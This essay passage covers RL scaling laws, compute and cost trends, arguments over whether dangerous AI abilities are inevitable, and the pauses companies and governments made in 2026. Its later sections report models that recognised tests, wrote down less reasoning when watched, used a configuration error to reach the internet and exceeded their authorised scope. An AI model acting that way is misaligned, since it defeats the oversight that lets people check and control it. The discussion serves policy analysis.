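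Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models with up to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Larger models learned faster, but the benefit of extra size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. Results from the smaller models accurately predicted how fast the largest would learn. Training on mathematics did little to improve the models' programming or science, and it made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

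Forecasts become less reliable when a developer extends them further or applies them to a new skill. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were almost indistinguishable over the range they fitted. They then continued training to nearly twice the compute. A run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included programming problems flattened out as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics and for average scores held up well, but those for programming and planning were less dependable. A twofold extrapolation is also a modest test when companies are considering tenfold increases. (In two video-game-like environments, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions up to a hundredfold,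 but its models were not language models.)

It is also unclear how much of the gain from reinforcement learning is new ability. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, it has about a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. Reinforcement learning could raise its success rate on the first try to 50 percent without teaching it to do anything it could not already do occasionally. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics, where models did better on the first try but solved fewer problems than before when given 1,024 tries. On the planning task BoxNet, though, one model improved from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first try and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 tries. On hard puzzles in the chess experiments, reinforcement learning led the models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before.

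Greater reliability alone may be enough to make an ability dangerous, since an attacker who gets only one chance has little use for a method that works once in 200 tries. Network attacks, unlike tasks where people have to judge the result, are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether a simulated attack got in.

### Chips, money, power and text

Training compute for the leading language models was still growing fivefold a year in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49 percent more computing each year. Together these imply 5.2-fold yearly growth in compute, which is consistent with the trend. Individual models don't always follow it. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it came out six months later and relied more on reinforcement learning.

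Training costs are high but not yet prohibitive. If a leading model cost $500 million to train in 2025 and costs keep growing at this rate, one would cost about $6 billion in 2027 and $75 billion in 2029. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of combined capital spending for 2026, so the 2029 model would cost about a tenth of that. But much of that spending pays for computers that serve customers, and it seems unlikely that several companies would each spend $75 billion on a training run unless AI revenue grows enormously.

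The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold. If one such run used 5 percent of the world's AI chips and these growth rates continued, that share would double every year and reach 100 percent in a little over four years. The leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

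Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years. Their computing power could then grow only about as fast as total chip production. Speeding up production further would require dramatic changes in the economy, since AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Supplying electricity and building data centres also take time. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes. A centre of that size takes about two years to build, so a company that decides in 2027 that it needs much more capacity may have to wait until 2029. But some of the next increase is already planned. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects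 Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

Running models also requires fast memory and good connections between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on a measure that includes both, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. The time models spend thinking may therefore have more room to grow than chip sales suggest.

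A shortage of text is a problem mainly for pretraining. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run using as much compute as Grok-3 would need about 39 trillion tokens, and a run using a hundred times as much compute would need 390 trillion. The 130 million books in Andy Jones's estimate would supply only about 18 trillion tokens if they average 100,000 words each. In 2024, AI researchers told The Information that high-quality text was running short and that training on text written by models was making new models too much like old ones.

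Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model generates its own attempts and developers can reuse problems many times. Tan and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used each problem up to 25 times, although using each one 100 times caused overfitting, where a model fits its training problems too closely and does worse on new ones. Developers still need problems with checkable answers, which many kinds of useful work don't provide. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord gives this as one reason to expect slower progress. He predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because new data centres and earlier increases in pretraining still had gains to deliver, so the rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with his prediction.

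### The same ability for less money

Even if the best models stopped improving, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, assumes that each year better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of compute by about three and better hardware multiplies it by another 1.4. Together these increase it tenfold every 1.6 years, with no rise in AI investment as a share of the economy, and the reply therefore expects immense growth in capabilities. By Ord's first argument, though, that conclusion again depends on small falls in loss being valuable.

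Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| What gets cheaper | Estimated yearly fall | Cost after three years if it starts at $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training to a given standard, from better algorithms alone (Forethought) | 3-fold | $37,000 |
| The same, with better hardware (*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*) | 4.2-fold | $13,000 |
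| Using a given ability, lower estimate (Epoch AI) | 5-fold | $8,000 |
| Using a given ability, higher estimate (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | $1,000 |

Epoch AI supports its estimate with an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Costs may be falling more slowly for ordinary work, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks.

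The falling price of using AI models matters for dangerous abilities because an attacker doesn't need the newest model. A simulated network attack that costs $4,000 to attempt today would cost $160 in two years if prices fell fivefold a year, or $40 if they fell tenfold, so an attacker could afford many more attempts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Even if progress at the leading companies slowed, dangerous abilities could still reach more people.

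A slowdown might not last. Forethought points out that people learn without reading the entire internet, so much more efficient ways to learn must be possible. If someone discovers one after companies have built enormous data centres for today's inefficient methods, they could apply it at full scale almost at once. Jones feared a similar overhang in 2020, in which progress was waiting on willingness to spend rather than on a better algorithm.

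## Does predictable progress make dangerous capabilities inevitable?

People who call a dangerous ability inevitable usually mean that it will appear if a developer uses enough compute, that some developer will use that much, and that nobody can stop them. A scaling law addresses only the first claim, and only partly, because it predicts a model's loss and not its abilities.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there is no longer any dispute about whether AI will become capable of some network attacks. Someone had funded the development of that ability, and nobody had stopped them. People still disagree about whether it is inevitable that models will gain abilities none has clearly shown, such as building a more capable successor without human help, and about how far existing abilities will spread.

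A dangerous capability may be far from inevitable even if each condition it depends on is very likely. Suppose, for illustration, that four conditions each have a 0.8 chance of holding: loss keeps falling, lower loss brings the dangerous capability, someone pays for the training run, and nobody stops them. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which makes the outcome slightly less likely than not.

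But the premises aren't independent. Someone is more likely to pay for an ability that is worth a lot of money, and a government is more likely to step in if the danger is obvious. If four premises each have a 0.8 chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as high as 0.8, if they are always either all true or all false. It could also be as low as 0.2, if no two are ever false at the same time, or anywhere in between.

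The calculation also doesn't show when the ability will arrive. Suppose restraint has a 10 percent chance of breaking down in any given year. It has a 90 percent chance of lasting one year but only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten. It could therefore be right to expect the ability eventually but wrong to predict it for next year.

### The case that someone will build it

Dario Amodei made perhaps the best-known case for inevitability in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He is writing about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it might be only one or two years away.

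He writes that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He argues that the formula for building such a system is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. If one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries holds back, authoritarian countries will keep going, and he can't see how anyone could persuade them to stop or check that they had. Because trillions of dollars a year are at stake, even mild restraints are hard to pass.

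If powerful AI has been inevitable since the transistor was invented in 1947, we can infer very little from that about whether it will come in 2027 or 2047, and most decisions about safety depend on the date. Amodei also overstates the evidence for scaling laws. He says that models get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill that Anthropic can measure, but Lourie, Hu and Cho found a predictable trend on only 18 of 46 tests.

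Amodei calls the belief that disaster is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and he rejects the claim that powerful AI must turn against people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. One remedy, which complicates Amodei's own case, is for democratic countries to deny authoritarian ones advanced chips and the machines for making them. This would slow those countries by a few years, which the democracies could use to build AI more carefully.

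If export controls can hold back a country as large as China for years, then building powerful AI takes equipment that only a few companies make, as well as data and ambition. Amodei could fairly reply that delaying powerful AI by a few years doesn't stop it. But then he and his critics disagree mainly about how long people could delay it, and "inevitable" is the wrong word for that disagreement.

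Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why an ability tends to spread after someone has built it. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations produce. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

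A leading company might be the first to build a model with some dangerous ability. As costs fall, a medium-sized company could build one too, and later so could a hobbyist. By then the leading company would have a stronger model, perhaps with a new dangerous ability that the other two would also reach in time. Costs can fall fast. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training a program to recognise images in a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year.

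Even if all the leading companies recognise that a model would be uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, falling training costs will eventually let someone else build one. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few developers can develop the dangerous capability. A longer pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing resources, and they warn that even this might fail.

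The most dangerous abilities will probably appear first at a handful of companies with enormous budgets, few enough for a government to find and regulate. Pilz and colleagues recommend doing so, at least for a time. Many of the efficiency gains, which they treat as something that simply happens, come from research at these companies, so stopping that work might also slow the spread of dangerous abilities. These abilities can spread faster when someone steals a model's parameters or downloads an open-weight model, because neither person pays for training. Pilz and colleagues leave these routes out of their model at first but discuss them later.

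### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, thinks people greatly overestimate how hard it is to refrain from developing a technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could. She lists several that she guesses are very valuable but that safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed. One is vaccines against strep A, which the US drug regulator banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning.

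Her best example is probably the genetic modification of people. It could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement not to. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

Progress can also be slow when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. The years after GPT-3 fit that conclusion well, since nobody made the hundredfold increase in compute that Andy Jones thought companies could immediately afford.

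People can slow AI development without a global treaty. Researchers can choose other subjects, funders can move their money, chip makers can refuse customers, and laboratories can agree in advance on what would make them stop. Social norms also restrain people. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, for example, however handsome they are, because others would find it odd. Grace thinks people who worry about AI instead picture coordination as a treaty that every country signs against its own interests. She also suspects that they treat any pressure to build AI as irresistible and any delay that isn't permanent as worthless.

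She adds that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers has no economic value to them, so nobody would build one except by mistake. This is true, but most people fear just such a mistake. Every generation of models so far has been useful to its developer, and a company used to that may not recognise a model that would be destructive.

Grace's cases show that restraint happens, but they are easier cases than AI. A norm against training dangerous AI needs much better compliance than the norm against gene editing, because someone who breaks it might harm millions of people, rather than causing a scandal and harming a few children. A language model can also start earning money within weeks of its release, while a vaccine needs years of trials before anyone can sell it. The vaccine ban was also not obviously a good thing, and Grace describes some of this caution as probably excessive.

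Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because states badly want them. Many states that could have built them have not, and Grace considers non-proliferation an impressive feat of coordination. Non-proliferation is easier because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. Advanced chips could play a similar role for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most leading AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to Pilz and colleagues, a few cloud companies probably own a large fraction of all AI compute.

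Scaling laws help regulators here, because a regulator knows where to look for dangerous abilities if they depend on very large training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that monitoring every run above 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10²⁰. But the threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁰ in under 13. Oversight of large data centres could therefore delay dangerous abilities for years, perhaps a decade, but not indefinitely on its own.

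### Does a pause store up a larger jump?

Some critics argue that slowing down would make things worse. If governments banned larger training runs for three years, chips would keep improving, researchers would find better algorithms, and companies would have more money to spend. When the ban ended, someone could train a model far beyond any earlier one. This is the overhang Jones described, except that it would be created by a law rather than a lack of conviction.

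A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024), a post that disputes this argument, estimated that the first run after the ban would be about 32,000 times larger in effect. He assumed that in each of the three years, chips would get four times better, algorithms would improve by the same factor, and companies would be willing to double their spending on a single run. His figure for chips is far too high, because he assumes a new generation every year, and Nvidia has taken about two years over each generation of the gaming cards he uses as examples.

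More modest rates lead to a different result. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year. In Ord's essay for Forethought, algorithms cut the compute needed to a third. The last column below shows what would happen without a ban if spending on the largest runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year.

| Growth over three years | Ban, commenter's rates | Ban, modest rates | No ban, modest rates |
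| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing per dollar | 64 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 | 27 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 8 | 43 |
| Combined effect | about 33,000 | about 710 | about 3,800 |

A factor of 710 equals about two years and five months of ordinary progress. So even if developers could use all of it on the first day after the ban, they would be about seven months behind where they would have been without the ban. The pause would not bring dangerous abilities forward. Its drawback would be that developers would never build the models in between, so safety researchers could not study them and governments could not get used to them.

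That cost could still outweigh the delay. "Against 'argument from overhang risk'" says this requires two things. Researchers must learn most of what they need from models that are close to superhuman, and the rebound must be so fast that they get less time to study such models than they would have had without a pause. The post accepts the first claim for the sake of argument and disputes the second. Chips, algorithms, data centres and trained staff all depend on demand from the companies that train the largest models, so a pause would slow progress on all of them. Many of the missing steps would also have to happen one after another. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would have taken only a couple of years without a pause, developers would have to rebound within months for researchers to lose much.

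The commenters replied, with good reason, that a ban on larger training runs might hardly slow the chip industry, because companies also need chips to run existing models for their customers and Nvidia sells chips for video games too. Heavy spending on data centres since then supports their argument. A company could even switch computers from serving customers to training on the day the ban ended.

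Owning the computers isn't enough to catch up fully after a pause, though. AI Impacts compares two possibilities, that progress after a pause resumes at its old rate or that it catches up to where it would have been. The truth is somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. A team will do better at a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Each generation of models also brings in revenue, attracts investors and helps with research, and companies would lose those benefits during a pause.

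The design of the rule matters at least as much. Stored-up compute causes a jump only if the limit ends suddenly or if someone evades it. A ceiling that rises gradually would release the compute in small steps. Another commenter preferred to delay the opening of chip factories, because nobody can quickly make up for five years of missing chips. The overhang argument is therefore a fair warning about a fixed ban with an end date, and a weak objection to slowing down in general. (Christiano's trade between days now and days later has the same structure, with the pause as the reverse of his speed-up.)

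### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes a similar OpenAI clause from 2025, which lets the company relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. She explains that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers every week, so no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer.

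These two decisions are good evidence for Amodei's view of competition. They also show that the obstacle is fear of what rivals will do, and a rule that applied to everyone could remove that fear.

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that would let companies and countries slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the world lacks these tools and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but it doesn't call for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, also signed, so he evidently doesn't believe that the laws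 leave people with no choice.

OpenAI did stop some of its own work that summer. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it held back its largest training run while it tightened security. Rodriguez calls this decision admirable and expensive, but finds what followed less admirable. Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading. The outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

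The next pause came after a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

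Amodei changed his position in the same month. In January he had thought that only a slight moderation in the pace of development was realistic, and in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Building AI was no harder in September than in January, and the scaling curves hadn't changed, so these factors can't determine whether a slowdown is possible.

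Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists strong pressures against them. The companies compete with each other, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards very large public share offerings, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. OpenAI did say it would not go public that year while it worked on safety, so companies can resist at least one of these pressures.

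In late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, under which the companies would police themselves.

The two governments had by then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about advanced AI. Shortly before that agreement, China had dismissed the companies' campaign as a "Cold War tactic", a phrase TechRadar asked several experts about in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). The incident channel is useful, but it doesn't limit anyone's training runs. Amodei's claim in January that authoritarian countries would never agree to stop is still untested, because the United States has not offered to slow down in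 return.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, several of the companies again called for limits, within hours of each other, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. In a second part to his essay, Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government could have the power to block training runs and releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Hassabis supported a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

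By then, eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without any new law or real enforcement, and the companies were still producing dangerous abilities while asking for limits on them. On the day of the new appeals, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

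Critics attacked the proposals from two sides. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect large companies from smaller competitors. He wrote that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. He may well be right about the costs. But if Pilz and colleagues are correct, small models will eventually reach the abilities that worry people today, so permanently exempting them would leave a growing gap in oversight.

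The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Anthropic is part of the race it wants to slow. Amodei defends the company's strategy as setting an example that others will copy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its good practices, and that he thinks even the best of those practices are badly inadequate. If Anthropic's participation makes others go faster, that weakens the case for inevitability, because what "others will build anyway" depends partly on the company's own choices.

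### Did the pauses change the trend?

The pauses of 2026 were real, and they were short.

| Decision | Length | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models close to release (August) | Two weeks | It resumed |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned run (August) | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models (September) | 11 days | It resumed without internet access |
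| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No date given | Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (autumn) | Six weeks | Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November |

The August figures come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the length of the September pause comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

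Pauses of this length would not show up in the measurements. In November Epoch AI's capabilities index was gaining 14 points a year, which is 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 in six weeks. A delay at one company also lowers the best score only if that company is in the lead, and only until another company overtakes it. In the clearest case, OpenAI cancelled a model's release over safety concerns, and two months later a model with the next version number was at or near the top of the index.

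So far, the pauses have caused delays of days or weeks without changing the rate of progress. A company that pauses once and then resumes at its old speed reaches the same abilities slightly later. A pause can still be useful, as when OpenAI used one to fix flaws that its agents could have exploited.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would work differently because it would recur with every generation. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months. If it had to wait another 60 to 90 days each time, the cycle would stretch to eight or nine months, and the company would produce a quarter to a third fewer generations a year. The effect would probably be smaller than that, because the company could keep working with its previous model while it waited, but it would grow as models did more of the research. The rule would also have to cover every leading company, including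 those in China, or the companies it covered would fall behind.
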